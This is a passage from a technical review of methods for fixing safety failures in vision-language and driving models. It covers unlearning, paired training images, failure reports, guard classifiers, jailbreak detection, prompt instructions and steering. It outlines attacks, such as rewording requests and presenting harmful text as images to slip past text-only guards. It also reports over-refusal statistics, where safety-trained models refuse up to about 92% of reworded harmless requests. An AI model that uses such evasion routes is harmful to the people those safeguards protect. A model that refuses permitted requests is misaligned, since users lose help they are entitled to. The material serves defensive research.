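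Small rewordings that kept a request's meaning restored harmful answers. In the 7B model, the attack success rate rose from 0.23% to 24.66% with a single version of each request, and to 54.98% when a request counted as a success if any of several versions drew a harmful answer. Similar rewordings of harmless requests raised the refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%. Before safety training, the model had refused 0.36% of the harmless requests, whether reworded or not.

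Chen and colleagues also tested the cause directly. Hiding the telltale features from the model moved the probability of a refusal in the predicted direction, while rewordings without those features had little effect. Blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference, so this shortcut was in the text.

The design of VLGuard helps explain the problem. Each harmless image came with both a harmful and a harmless request, so for those images a model could tell which answer to give only from the wording. The problem is not limited to supervised fine-tuning. A model trained by reinforcement learning on SPA-VL, a set of preference pairs, learned different associations, and rewording harmless requests raised its refusal rate from about 39% to 79%.

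### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues address this problem by training without reference refusals, so the model has no refusal to link to a phrase. They use unlearning, which is training meant to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. They adapted two unlearning methods from text-only models. Both replace the first term of the objective and keep a weighted loss on ordinary examples.

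Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works like direct preference optimisation with only the worse answer of each pair. It lowers the probability that the model assigns to unwanted text:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(P_new / P_old))

P_new is the probability under the model in training, P_old is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.6 and used only the harmful requests, without answers. At the start, the two probabilities are equal and the loss is about 2.3. When P_new has fallen to a hundredth of P_old, the loss is about 0.2 and can fall little further, which limits how much the method changes the model.

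Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead:

loss = ‖activations for harmful text − c × random vector‖²

Here the harmful text is a request joined to a harmful answer, and c sets the size of the target. The loss pulls the activations in a few early layers towards noise, so that later layers have little to build a coherent harmful answer from. A second loss keeps the activations on ordinary examples close to those of the starting model. Both methods often made VLMs unstable when used without ordinary fine-tuning.

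The table gives results on VLGuard's test set for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent.

| Training | Attack success | Attack success, reworded | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

The paper's headline result is that unlearning reduced attack success by up to 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by over 84.20%. These figures match the percentage-point differences between supervised fine-tuning and RMU after rewording. Attack success in a 13B model was 69.23% with fine-tuning and 8.96% with RMU, while unnecessary refusals in the 7B model were 91.76% and 7.56%. Unlearning clearly weakened the shortcut, although rewording still raised both error rates several-fold.

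The unlearned models' responses to harmful requests are less reassuring. The RMU model refused only 4.75% of these requests and gave an irrelevant response to 93.96%. An irrelevant response may be acceptable when someone asks for weapons instructions. It would be a bad response to the rooftop photograph, where the user may be thinking of suicide and needs help, and it would not warn the runner about the cliff.

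The scoring also favours unlearning. The judging model was instructed to label an answer irrelevant if it was vague, poorly written or nonsensical, so a garbled harmful answer could count as safe. For harmless requests, Chen and colleagues counted only refusals. If the RMU model treats a harmless request as harmful, it will probably give an irrelevant reply, which the over-refusal rate won't include.

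Accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by about one point on average, which suggests that the models answer everyday questions nearly as well as before. But those benchmarks do not focus on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where such errors are most likely. Using only a tenth of the unsafe examples recovered most of the lost accuracy but left the RMU model with an attack success rate of 22.12% after rewording. All these results come from the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, which is now an old model. Unlearning on text alone can carry over to images, which is a question of transfer between failure modes.

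### Training on pairs that differ only in the image

The other way to remove a shortcut is to make it useless in the training data. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 10,115 pairs with identical requests but different images, so that one combination of request and image is safe and the other is unsafe.

Qwen3-VL-235B wrote requests that were harmless as text but unsafe with a particular picture, and an image editor then changed the picture to make the combination safe. For other pairs, the editor turned a safe combination into an unsafe one. Editing in both directions keeps a model from learning to use traces of editing as a shortcut for judging safety. Three models voted on the labels, and Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if one version was labeled safe and the other unsafe.

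Training combines direct preference optimisation with a second loss that compares images instead of answers:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(answer, matching image) − r(answer, other image)])

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. In the runner example, ordinary running tips should become more probable with the walkway than with the cliff, and the warning more probable with the cliff. If the model learns to respond only to the wording, both r values change equally and the loss stays at its starting value of about 0.69. The model can reduce the loss only by using the image.

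Wu and colleagues trained three VLMs and measured safety on eight sets of harmful requests. The average score rose from 71.5% to 96.9% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 80.8% to 96.9% in InternVL3.5-8B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which started out the safest, it rose from 92.0% to 96.4%.

The image pairs account for only part of these gains. All the models first went through supervised fine-tuning on ContraSafe-VL's preferred answers. When Wu and colleagues then trained on other preference datasets, the best of these came within 0.8 to 1.4 points of the complete method. The gap was larger on VLSBench, where the images carry the unsafe intent: 2.7 to 4.2 points. Image pairs should help most there, but the comparison also changed the preference answers, so it cannot isolate the effect of the pairs.

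These scores cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues also report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than the other datasets achieved. The dataset still does not fully rule out wording shortcuts, because about 62% of its 53,101 examples are unpaired and the pairing does not prevent a phrase from being much more common among unsafe examples.

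### Examples that a failure report should supply

The near misses in a failure report can prevent these shortcuts if engineers choose ones that closely match the failures. For the runner at the cliff edge, the report could supply the following cases.

| Case | Example | Shortcut it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, harmless image | Running tips with a clean walkway | Warning whenever the user mentions running |
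| Same image, harmless request | The cliff with a question about the type of rock | Warning whenever a cliff appears |
| Same request, blank image | Running tips with a white square | Objecting to any image |
| Varied wording | Questions, commands and indirect requests, equally common in safe and unsafe cases | Reacting to a turn of phrase |
| Edits in both directions | Cliffs turned into walkways and walkways into cliffs | Reacting to traces of editing |

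Training needs both matched cases that change the request and matched cases that change the image, because a model can learn to ignore whichever input stays the same. With VLGuard's harmless images, for example, only the request changes, so the model can ignore the picture. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes SSU-Bench, a set of matched inputs that includes both kinds. Half the set keeps the image fixed and changes a single item in the text, whose danger depends on the image, while the other half keeps the text fixed and changes the image. The set is designed for comparing a model's internal states on safe and unsafe inputs, so the same cases that guard against shortcuts can also support a diagnosis.

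Some requests are harmful whatever image comes with them, so the report needs to pair each one with a matched harmless request instead of a harmless image. *DUAL-Bench* shows how to do this by pairing harmful prompts with safe reframings in each of 12 categories. It also includes versions of its harmful images that are rotated or have smaller text, different backgrounds or Chinese wording. The harmless examples need similar variations, or the model may learn to treat rotated text as a sign of harm.

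Harmful requests should vary in task as well as wording. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents 15,401 harmful items in two forms, once as a question about the image and once as a task to locate something in it. Models refused the location tasks much less often. A report that contains only questions would miss this, and so would a repair based on it. The paper's remedy mixes in harmless examples with answers produced by the model itself, which improved safety in both forms while limiting over-refusal. Training on the model's own answers is less likely to change how it handles harmless requests.

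The report should also specify how to score the matched cases. A model that ignores the image responds correctly to one of the two pictures in each pair, so it scores 50% if each half counts separately and zero if both halves must be right.

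## Training on written diagnoses of unsafe driving plans

A failure report can also serve as training material. The model reads an account of what was wrong with its answer and tries again, or it learns to write such an account. Driving is the clearest test of this idea because a simulator can check both the failure and the correction, for example that a planned path hits a cyclist and the corrected path does not. The failures in this section are unsafe actions, mainly collisions and leaving the road, so the results don't directly apply to refusals.

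### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NAVSIM*, gives a model the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, asks for a plan for the next four seconds, and simulates that plan while all other road users follow their recorded paths. Each plan receives a Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), and a model's result is the average over about 12,000 test scenes:

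PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Colliding with a cyclist or leaving the road therefore reduces the score for the whole scene to zero. The other terms reward progress along the route (EP), a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

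Researchers usually multiply the score by 100. On that scale, a car that holds its speed and direction scores 20.6, and the human drivers score 94.8. When Dauner and colleagues trained one model three times with different random seeds, it scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so a difference of a few tenths between two methods may be due to chance.

### ELF-VLA: a report that helps the model try again

A model trained with GRPO learns little from a scene in which every attempt fails, because GRPO only compares the attempts with one another. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ELF-VLA, which adds a better plan to the comparison. The driving model, built on InternVL3-8B, writes out its reasoning and then lists eight points, half a second apart, for the car to pass through. When a plan scores below 80, a larger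 teacher VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, writes a five-part report. The right-hand column summarises a sample report on a failed right turn.

| Part of the report | What the teacher assesses | Sample report |
|---|---|---|
| Intended manoeuvre | Whether the model chose the right action | Right choice, poor execution |
| Reasoning | Whether the model considered the right objects | It overlooked a vehicle 18.23 metres ahead and 6.31 metres to the right |
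| Safety failure | Collisions and leaving the road | A collision, but the car stayed on the road |
| Efficiency failure | Following distance and progress | Unsafe following distance and too little progress |
| Correction | What to change | Adjust the steering, stay within 0.2 metres of the lane centre and hold about 5 metres per second |

The teacher doesn't have to work all this out from the image. Its prompt also contains the path that the human driver took and the simulator's scores for the failed plan. Training on a scene then works as follows:

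1. The driving model makes eight attempts.
2. The teacher writes a report on each attempt that scores below 80. The others get a short standard confirmation.
3. The driving model reads each plan with its feedback and writes a new plan.
4. The simulator scores the new plans. The program randomly picks one that beats all eight original attempts and adds it to the batch. If there is none, it adds a copy of the best original.
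5. GRPO trains the model on all nine plans as responses to the original input, without the report.

The last step matters because the car will have no teacher on the road. Suppose the eight attempts each get a reward of 0 and the corrected plan gets 1. The nine rewards have an average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the corrected plan gets an advantage of about +2.83 and each failed attempt about −0.35.

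One difficulty is that the model might almost never write the corrected plan without the report. For these plans, Luo and colleagues therefore replace GRPO's usual probability term with

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token without the report. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases f by 0.076, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases f by only 0.001. Training thus concentrates on the parts of the plan that the model finds unlikely. Without this change, the final score was 89.3 instead of 91.0.

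### What the reports added

Luo and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler forms of reinforcement learning. All figures are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Training | PDMS | No at-fault collision (NC) | Time to collision (TTC) | Progress (EP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 87.4 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 81.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 89.0 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
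| With human trajectories added | 89.2 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| With rule-based feedback | 89.6 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 84.5 |
| With five-part reports | 91.0 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 85.3 |

Adding the human driver's path to the batch increased progress but made the model drive closer to danger. The overall gain of 0.2 could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues attribute the weak result to human paths differing too much from anything the model would write. The rule-based feedback gave the model little more than its score and a statement that the plan was wrong.

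The five-part reports beat the rule-based feedback by 1.4 points, which is probably more than chance. But the reports contain much more than a diagnosis. The teacher has seen the human path, so its corrections can include target positions and speeds that lead the model towards a good answer. No experiment tested the corrections without the diagnosis, so the result supports detailed feedback in general but doesn't show that the model benefits from an explanation of why it failed. The share of plans with the right manoeuvre rose only from 79.3% with plain reinforcement learning to 80.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from carrying out manoeuvres better.

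During training, the reports also reduced the share of scenes in which every attempt scored below 80, from 2.73% with plain reinforcement learning to 1.08%. It is unclear whether the second figure counts the corrected plans, which the model wrote when given a report. If it does, some of the reduction comes simply from including those plans.

ELF-VLA was built to correct persistent failures, but most of its benefit came from improving mediocre plans. When the teacher wrote reports only on plans that scored zero, the final score was 89.4. Raising the score threshold for reports to 50 increased the final score to 90.1, and raising it to 80 increased the final score to 91.0. At a threshold of 90, the final score fell to 89.8.

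The choice of scenes also mattered. Luo and colleagues kept 24,000 of their 85,000 training scenes, dropping those the model already handled reliably. The score was 88.9 with 24,000 random scenes and 89.1 with all 85,000. These runs apparently included the reports, which would mean the reports help only when training concentrates on scenes where the model fails or is inconsistent.

Adding more corrected plans per scene lowered the score, from 91.0 with one to 89.7 with two and 89.0 with four, which is no better than plain reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues suggest that several corrected plans distract the model. The advantage formula points to a more specific explanation. With eight failures, going from one successful correction to four raises the average reward to 0.33. Each correction's advantage falls from +2.83 to +1.41, and each failure's doubles from −0.35 to −0.71. The training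 loss averages over the corrections, so having four does not make up for the smaller advantage. The model therefore gets a weaker push towards the plan that works and a stronger push away from its current behaviour.

The extra places in the batch may also add little new information. Where the model already drives fairly well, few new plans beat its best attempt, and the program fills the remaining places with copies of it. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment in the study distinguishes between them.

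### RefineDrive's objections and its alternative

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes two parts of this approach. A teacher model can misplace the event, blame the wrong cause or contradict the simulation. The human driver's path may also change the plan far more than the failure requires. If a car clips a parked van during an otherwise sound turn, it may need to move over by only half a metre, whereas the human driver may have approached the turn quite differently.

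The sample report from ELF-VLA supports the concern about teachers. It gives the car's position at "t=8 seconds", although the plan lasts only four seconds. The teacher evidently treated the eighth point as the eighth second. The report also says this position shows too little progress, but it is six centimetres further forward than the human driver's and about 1.8 metres to the side.

RefineDrive takes its diagnoses from the simulator. Sun and colleagues run the driving model, built on Qwen3.5-4B, on the training scenes and keep the plans that cause a collision or take the car off the road. For a collision, a program records the time, the kind of object the car hits, and the object's position relative to the car and in the camera image. The program discards the case if it cannot reliably locate the object in the image, because the model could not learn to report an object that isn't visible.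 If the car leaves the road, the program records when and on which side.

To find a correction, the program searches a collection of human paths from the training set for the safe path closest to the failed one:

1. It groups the paths by their pattern of motion and starts with the group that the failed plan belongs to.
2. It ranks the paths in that group by their distance from the failed plan, based on position and heading at each point.
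3. It simulates them in the failed scene, nearest first, and stops at the first that causes no collision, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision.
4. If none qualifies, it moves on to the next most similar group. It gives up when it runs out of paths or reaches a search limit.

The model then receives the scene and its failed plan and learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the diagnosis followed by the corrected path. It writes diagnoses only during training and plans directly from the scene on the road.

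Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that puts safety before progress:

reward = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

F is 1 if the plan passes all three safety checks and 0 otherwise. S, between 0 and 1, is higher when the car keeps a larger safety margin or when a violation happens later. P is progress. An unsafe plan can earn at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision. Unlike PDMS, this reward also distinguishes between two plans that both crash. GRPO can therefore learn something even when every attempt fails, the situation that ELF-VLA uses reports to address.

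Sun and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with each reward. Using PDMS itself as the reward raised progress from 82.0 to 87.2 and the overall score from 88.6 to 91.1, but it lowered both safety measures, NC from 98.7 to 98.2 and TTC from 95.9 to 94.9. The model trained with the layered reward achieved the same progress with no loss on either safety measure, and its overall score reached 91.7.

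### How much the diagnosis contributes

RefineDrive raised the score from 87.7 to 91.7. Sun and colleagues also trained versions without the diagnosis, versions that used human paths as the corrections, and versions with no correction training. The last three columns show results after reinforcement learning with the layered reward.

| Correction training | PDMS before reinforcement learning | PDMS after | NC after | TTC after | EP after |
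|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 91.2 | 97.8 | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| Human path and diagnosis | 88.2 | 91.6 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 89.0 |
| Nearest safe path, no diagnosis | 88.3 | 91.3 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 87.5 |
| Nearest safe path and diagnosis | 88.6 | 91.7 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 87.2 |

The diagnosis alone added 0.3 points before reinforcement learning and 0.4 after it. Reinforcement learning without any correction training accounts for 3.5 points of the 4.0-point total gain. Since Dauner and colleagues' three training runs differed by more than a point, the overall score is weak evidence that the diagnosis helps.

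The safety measures give somewhat more evidence that the diagnosis helps. With it, NC rose from 98.2 to 98.7, equivalent to avoiding a collision in about 60 of the 12,000 test scenes. This 0.5-point gain is larger than the 0.3-point variation in NC across repeated runs of the older model. The diagnosis also raised the scores for staying on the road and time to collision, but slightly reduced progress. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether these gains are reliable.

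The evidence on over-correction is similar. Replacing human paths with the nearest safe ones added 0.4 points before reinforcement learning but only 0.1 after it. The final model caused fewer collisions but made less progress, so the choice of correction affected its caution more than its overall score. The nearest safe paths had a slightly lower average PDMS than the human ones (95.4 versus 95.8), so these effects did not come from better plans.

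### Teacher-written or simulator-derived diagnoses

RefineDrive's higher score does not settle the dispute. The two studies used different base models, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.2 with the layered reward and no correction training, already above ELF-VLA's 91.0. Sun and colleagues also never trained their model on teacher-written diagnoses, so they did not test whether errors in such diagnoses make a repair worse.

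ELF-VLA has some protection against such errors. The model receives the report as an input, and a new plan joins the batch as a correction only if it scores higher than every original attempt, so a wrong report that leads to a bad plan mostly just wastes effort. But the simulator scores only the path. If the teacher misjudges where a vehicle is and the model repeats the mistake in its reasoning, that reasoning is still rewarded when the path is good. In RefineDrive, the model learns to write the diagnosis itself, so training would directly teach it any errors in the diagnoses.

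The two kinds of diagnosis also provide different information. A simulator can show that the car hit a cyclist after 2.5 seconds, but not whether the model overlooked the cyclist, misjudged the distance or expected the cyclist to stop. The teacher does offer such an explanation, but neither study tested its diagnoses by changing the image or the model's internal activations. A sensible combination would take the time, place and object from the simulator and treat the teacher's explanation of the model's reasoning as a hypothesis.

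Other studies suggest that the written explanation may matter less than access to a good path. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) computed a safe path for each dangerous scene and wrote a four-part analysis based on how the failed path differed from it. As in ELF-VLA, the model used the analysis to write corrected plans for reinforcement learning. This step alone raised PDMS from 88.5 to 88.6, while using the safe and unsafe paths directly as reference points raised it to 88.9. However, *SafeAlign-VLA* froze the language model during reinforcement learning and trained only the small part that outputs the path, so the written analysis may have had little room to help.

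*FIRE-VLA* (Dou, 2026) used the human driver's path instead of a written report. When all attempts at a scene were poor, a frozen copy of the driving model received the path the human went on to take, and the driving model learned to match the copy's predictions. On 6,019 held-out examples, persistent failures (four attempts that were all similarly poor) made up 11.20% of cases, compared with 13.03% with plain GRPO. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.11 to 2.55 percentage points. Failure was measured by distance from the human path, not by collisions, and the method used extra computation. Still, ELF-VLA's teacher also receives the human path, so part of ELF-VLA's benefit may come from that information and not from the explanation.

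### What a replayed scene cannot test

NAVSIM is non-reactive, so if the tested car brakes sharply, the car behind continues along its recorded path. The score does not count the resulting rear-end collision as the tested car's fault. The model also plans only once per scene, so small errors cannot build up over a longer drive. Dauner and colleagues warn that a model with a high PDMS may not drive well in a longer simulation where it keeps planning. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) cites the need for reactive traffic as a main reason to simulate traffic instead of replaying recordings.

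There is some evidence that corrections learned from replayed traffic carry over to traffic that reacts. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired a planner that chooses from 4,096 stored paths. The planner is not a VLA and uses no written reports. After five rounds of correction in replayed traffic, its score on a set of hard scenarios rose from 60.67 to 83.51, and from 65.25 to 78.38 when the other cars could react. But they trained and tested the planner on the same scenarios, so these gains may not extend to new ones.

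The comparison also supports the objection that a human driver's path can be a poor correction once the car has moved away from where the human was. When corrections guided the car back towards the human's path, the score in replayed traffic peaked at 67.34 after two rounds and fell to 63.58 after five. The same simple fine-tuning reached 76.17 after five rounds when the corrections were safe paths chosen for the car's actual position.

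A simulator also checks only what its designers included. PDMS doesn't cover traffic lights or stop signs, so a plan that runs a red light without hitting anyone loses no points. RefineDrive's diagnoses are narrower still, because they cover only collisions and leaving the road. On an extended version of the score that adds traffic rules, RefineDrive scored 94.4 for lane keeping, lower than five of the six other systems that Sun and colleagues list. They give no figure for the model before the repair, so the repair's effect on lane keeping is unknown.

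Harmful speech is much harder to verify than a collision. A simulator can record when and where a collision happens, but whether a cheerful reply to the rooftop photograph is harmful depends on what the user meant, and no simulation can show what the user would do next. A judging model would have to identify the failure and approve the correction instead. If the same model also wrote the diagnosis, an error in that diagnosis could lead it to approve a bad answer. A team that adapts this method to harmful requests should therefore have people check a sample of the reported failures and corrected answers before training on them.

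## Fixes that leave the weights unchanged, and how to choose a remedy

Developers can also repair a system without retraining the model. They can add a classifier that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, put safety instructions in the prompt, or use steering, which shifts the model's internal activations as it generates a response. These fixes are quick to add and easy to remove, but the fault stays in the model.

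### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

An input classifier, often called a guard, checks each request before it reaches the model and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of passing the request to the model. Otherwise the model receives the request unchanged. To build a guard for one failure mode, engineers need the report's failing examples, as well as its near misses to set the threshold.

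The guard must also receive the part of the request that contains the harm. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave three guards the same 100 harmful requests, once as text and once as pictures of that text. WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked all 100 written requests and none of the pictures. Llama Guard 3, also text-only, blocked 81 of the written requests and none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images too, blocked 99 in each form. The text-only guards also let every harmless picture through. They received no images, so adjusting their thresholds would not have changed how they handled pictures.

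A system's overall refusal rate can hide this gap. With InternVL3-8B behind a text-only guard, 91 of 100 responses to the pictures were refusals, but all of them came from the model, not the guard. Pixtral-12B, which refuses less readily, answered 60% of the pictures harmfully with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. A team can count a guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals with no extra work, because the guard always returns the same text.

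A test can also make a guard look more effective than it is. WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 disguised requests when it was given their original wording, which no guard in real use would have. It blocked only 28 to 30 when it was given the requests in the form an attacker would send.

False alarms are the main drawback. The results of Zhang and colleagues imply that WildGuard blocked about 13% of ordinary harmless text requests and 78% of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were about 1% and 10%. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, even a guard that blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about ten of them for every harmful request it receives.

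An output classifier checks the answer instead, so the user has to wait for the check to finish. One version, ECSO, has the model judge its own answer. If the model judges the answer harmful, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone. In the realistic version of the test with disguised requests, ECSO's effect on the attack success rate ranged from −7 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

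### From a few observed failures to a filter

A guard can learn from very few examples if a language model multiplies them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with text-only attacks on three models that are now old:

1. Collect one or more successful attacks of a given kind.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variants that apply the same approach to other harmful requests.
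3. Fine-tune the guard on these variants and on ordinary user requests.
4. Set the threshold so that the guard refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

After the guard trained on one example of each of six kinds of attack, along with variants generated from those examples, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions absent from its training data. Over both test sets together, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on the original examples and 1.3% of the time when it trained with the full set of variants. The altered versions still belonged to the six known kinds, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard would stop a wholly new kind of attack.

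Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but they would probably rise more on requests from other sources, because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of chats. Peng and colleagues also point out that fast patching suits failures that each do little harm. It is a poor defence when a single answer could cause a disaster, because the developer acts only after seeing an attack succeed.

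Later filters also cover images. *VLMShield* (2026) describes one that screens text and image together, and reports tests that include attacks designed to evade the filter, such as a short harmful passage inside a long harmless text.

### Detecting attacks without examples of them

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, did without attack examples altogether. Their detector reads the VLM's activations, on the theory that an attack which fools the model's output still leaves traces in earlier layers. It works as follows:

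1. For each layer, train a linear classifier on 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful inputs to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe.
2. Keep the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate. Each input now has a list of probabilities, one per layer.
3. Train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list and then rebuilds it, on 320 harmless inputs.
4. Flag any input whose list the autoencoder rebuilds badly, as measured by

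error = ‖original list − rebuilt list‖²

The autoencoder was trained only on harmless patterns, so an unusual pattern produces a large error. Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three VLMs and five kinds of attack. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher error than a randomly chosen harmless input. It averaged 0.9999 on each model.

The harmless questions in that test were easy to recognise as harmless. With a more varied set, MM-Vet2, the average fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the choice of threshold became a bigger problem. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of a third harmless set exceeded it. At that threshold, the detector caught every attack, and its scores imply false alarms on only 1–3% of the first harmless set. But the average error on MM-Vet2 exceeded the threshold for all three models, so many of its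 harmless questions would probably trigger an alarm. The detector seems to respond partly to how unfamiliar a question is.

A team that uses this method therefore needs harmless requests from its own users to set the threshold, but no attacks from the failure report. Training takes about 14 seconds, and each check takes 0.25 to 0.62 seconds. The method requires access to the model's activations, and Liang and colleagues warn that attackers might learn to manipulate the activations too.

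### Safety instructions

The quickest fix is to add an instruction to each request, such as "refuse if the image does not show enough to answer". This works on closed models and can go live as soon as someone has written and tested the wording. To write the instruction, the developer needs a failure report that describes in words when the model fails and includes near misses, which are similar requests the model should still answer.

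Safety instructions in the prompt can have large effects on older models. AdaShield selects a warning from a prepared pool and adds it to the prompt. In a comparison in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), AdaShield reduced Qwen-VL-7B's attack success rate on typeset harmful instructions from 94.0% to 19.7%, but the model's accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 79.8% to 68.9%. The reduction was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test set, where the model still answered 73.6% of harmful requests, down from 93.4%.

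The best position for an instruction differs between models. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three VLMs on harmless questions that the image could not answer, so the right response was to decline. An instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised InternVL3-8B's refusal rate by 38.9 points when it came before the question and 30.8 points when it came after. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose by 30.3 points with the instruction before the question and 45.2 points with it after. Moving the instruction changed whether the models answered in 14–24% of individual cases, more than the overall rates show.

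The instruction's meaning also mattered. When the instruction was to refuse dangerous requests and answer others normally, refusals changed by between −2.3 and +13.2 points, far less than with the instruction about evidence. A developer who wants a model to admit when it cannot see something should ask for that directly, because a general safety instruction is a poor substitute.

### Steering the activations

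Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, by adding a vector for a desired behaviour or subtracting one for an unwanted behaviour. Gupta and Chakraborty subtracted a vector to reduce refusals. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a vector to make VLMs decline questions about school subjects that a developer had ruled out. Their results concern topic limits, not harmful requests.

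To find the vector, they ran the model on forbidden questions twice, once as written and once with the start of a refusal ("Sorry,") attached, and took the difference between the average activations. They attached the start of a refusal rather than an instruction to refuse because a weakly trained model may ignore the instruction, and the difference would then not isolate refusal. A small trained network then predicts how to change the activations for each new question, and its gate learns to leave them unchanged for permitted questions.

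Without the protection for permitted questions, the steered model refused 95% of the forbidden questions but also 97% of the permitted ones. Adding the protection cut wrongful refusals to 0.5% and left refusals of forbidden questions at 95%. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused 95% of forbidden questions with steering, 54% after fine-tuning, and none with written instructions. The training set had 200 questions of each kind, so a failure report would have to include permitted examples as well as forbidden ones.

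Suresh and colleagues compared steering, instructions and further training on the same models. Training raised refusals the most, but the trained models sometimes refused and tried to answer in the same response. Steering had a smaller effect that carried over between instructions, and the researchers found no sign that it made the models refuse answerable questions indiscriminately.

### Self-Aware Safety Augmentation

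Wang and colleagues designed their method for models that detect a risk internally but fail to act on it. They found that the attention heads (parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) most important for refusal were mostly in early layers. Disabling five of them raised the attack success rate by an average of 47% on requests that the models had previously refused. However, harmful and harmless inputs were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers and became harder to distinguish again towards the output. The models therefore seemed to assess safety before they had fully processed the input.

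Their remedy feeds the later understanding back to an earlier layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it replaces the activations h₁₃ of layer 13 with

new h₁₃ = (h₁₃ · h₁₅ / h₁₅ · h₁₅) × h₁₅

This keeps only the part of the early vector that lies along the vector from layer 15. The model then continues from layer 13, and a linear probe takes the model's output scores for the first word and estimates the probability of harm. If that probability is above 0.5, the system refuses. The method combines steering with a classifier.

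The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks.

| Method | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | Typeset instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 56.9 |
| AdaShield | 16.6 | 73.6 | 11.8 | 52.6 |
| ECSO | 64.6 | 88.2 | 75.0 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
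| Self-Aware Safety Augmentation | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

With only 330 training examples, the method matched fine-tuning, but those examples came from the same six benchmarks as the tests. Harmful and harmless requests from different benchmarks also look different, which makes the probe's task easier. When Wang and colleagues trained the probe on VLGuard and tested it on MM-SafetyBench, it was right somewhat more than 80% of the time. It also wrongly flagged 4–13% of the harmless questions in MM-Vet, depending on the model.

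Steering raised the share of VLGuard's harmful requests that the probe caught in LLaVA from 59.2% to 94.4%. On MM-SafetyBench, the probe already caught 97.5% without steering. This feedback between layers therefore helped most with harder cases, which fits the diagnosis, though the study tried only three older VLMs.

### Early steering of reasoning models

Reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning can weaken a VLM's safety. On HADES, a set of attacks that use images, R1-Onevision had an attack success rate of 69.1%, compared with 19.1% for the model it was built from. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, argue that such models can still respond safely but rarely start down a safe path. Their method, SafeThink, steers through text and leaves the activations alone:

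1. The model writes one step of its reasoning.
2. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3 in the main tests, scores the reasoning so far.
3. If the score is too low, the system discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again.

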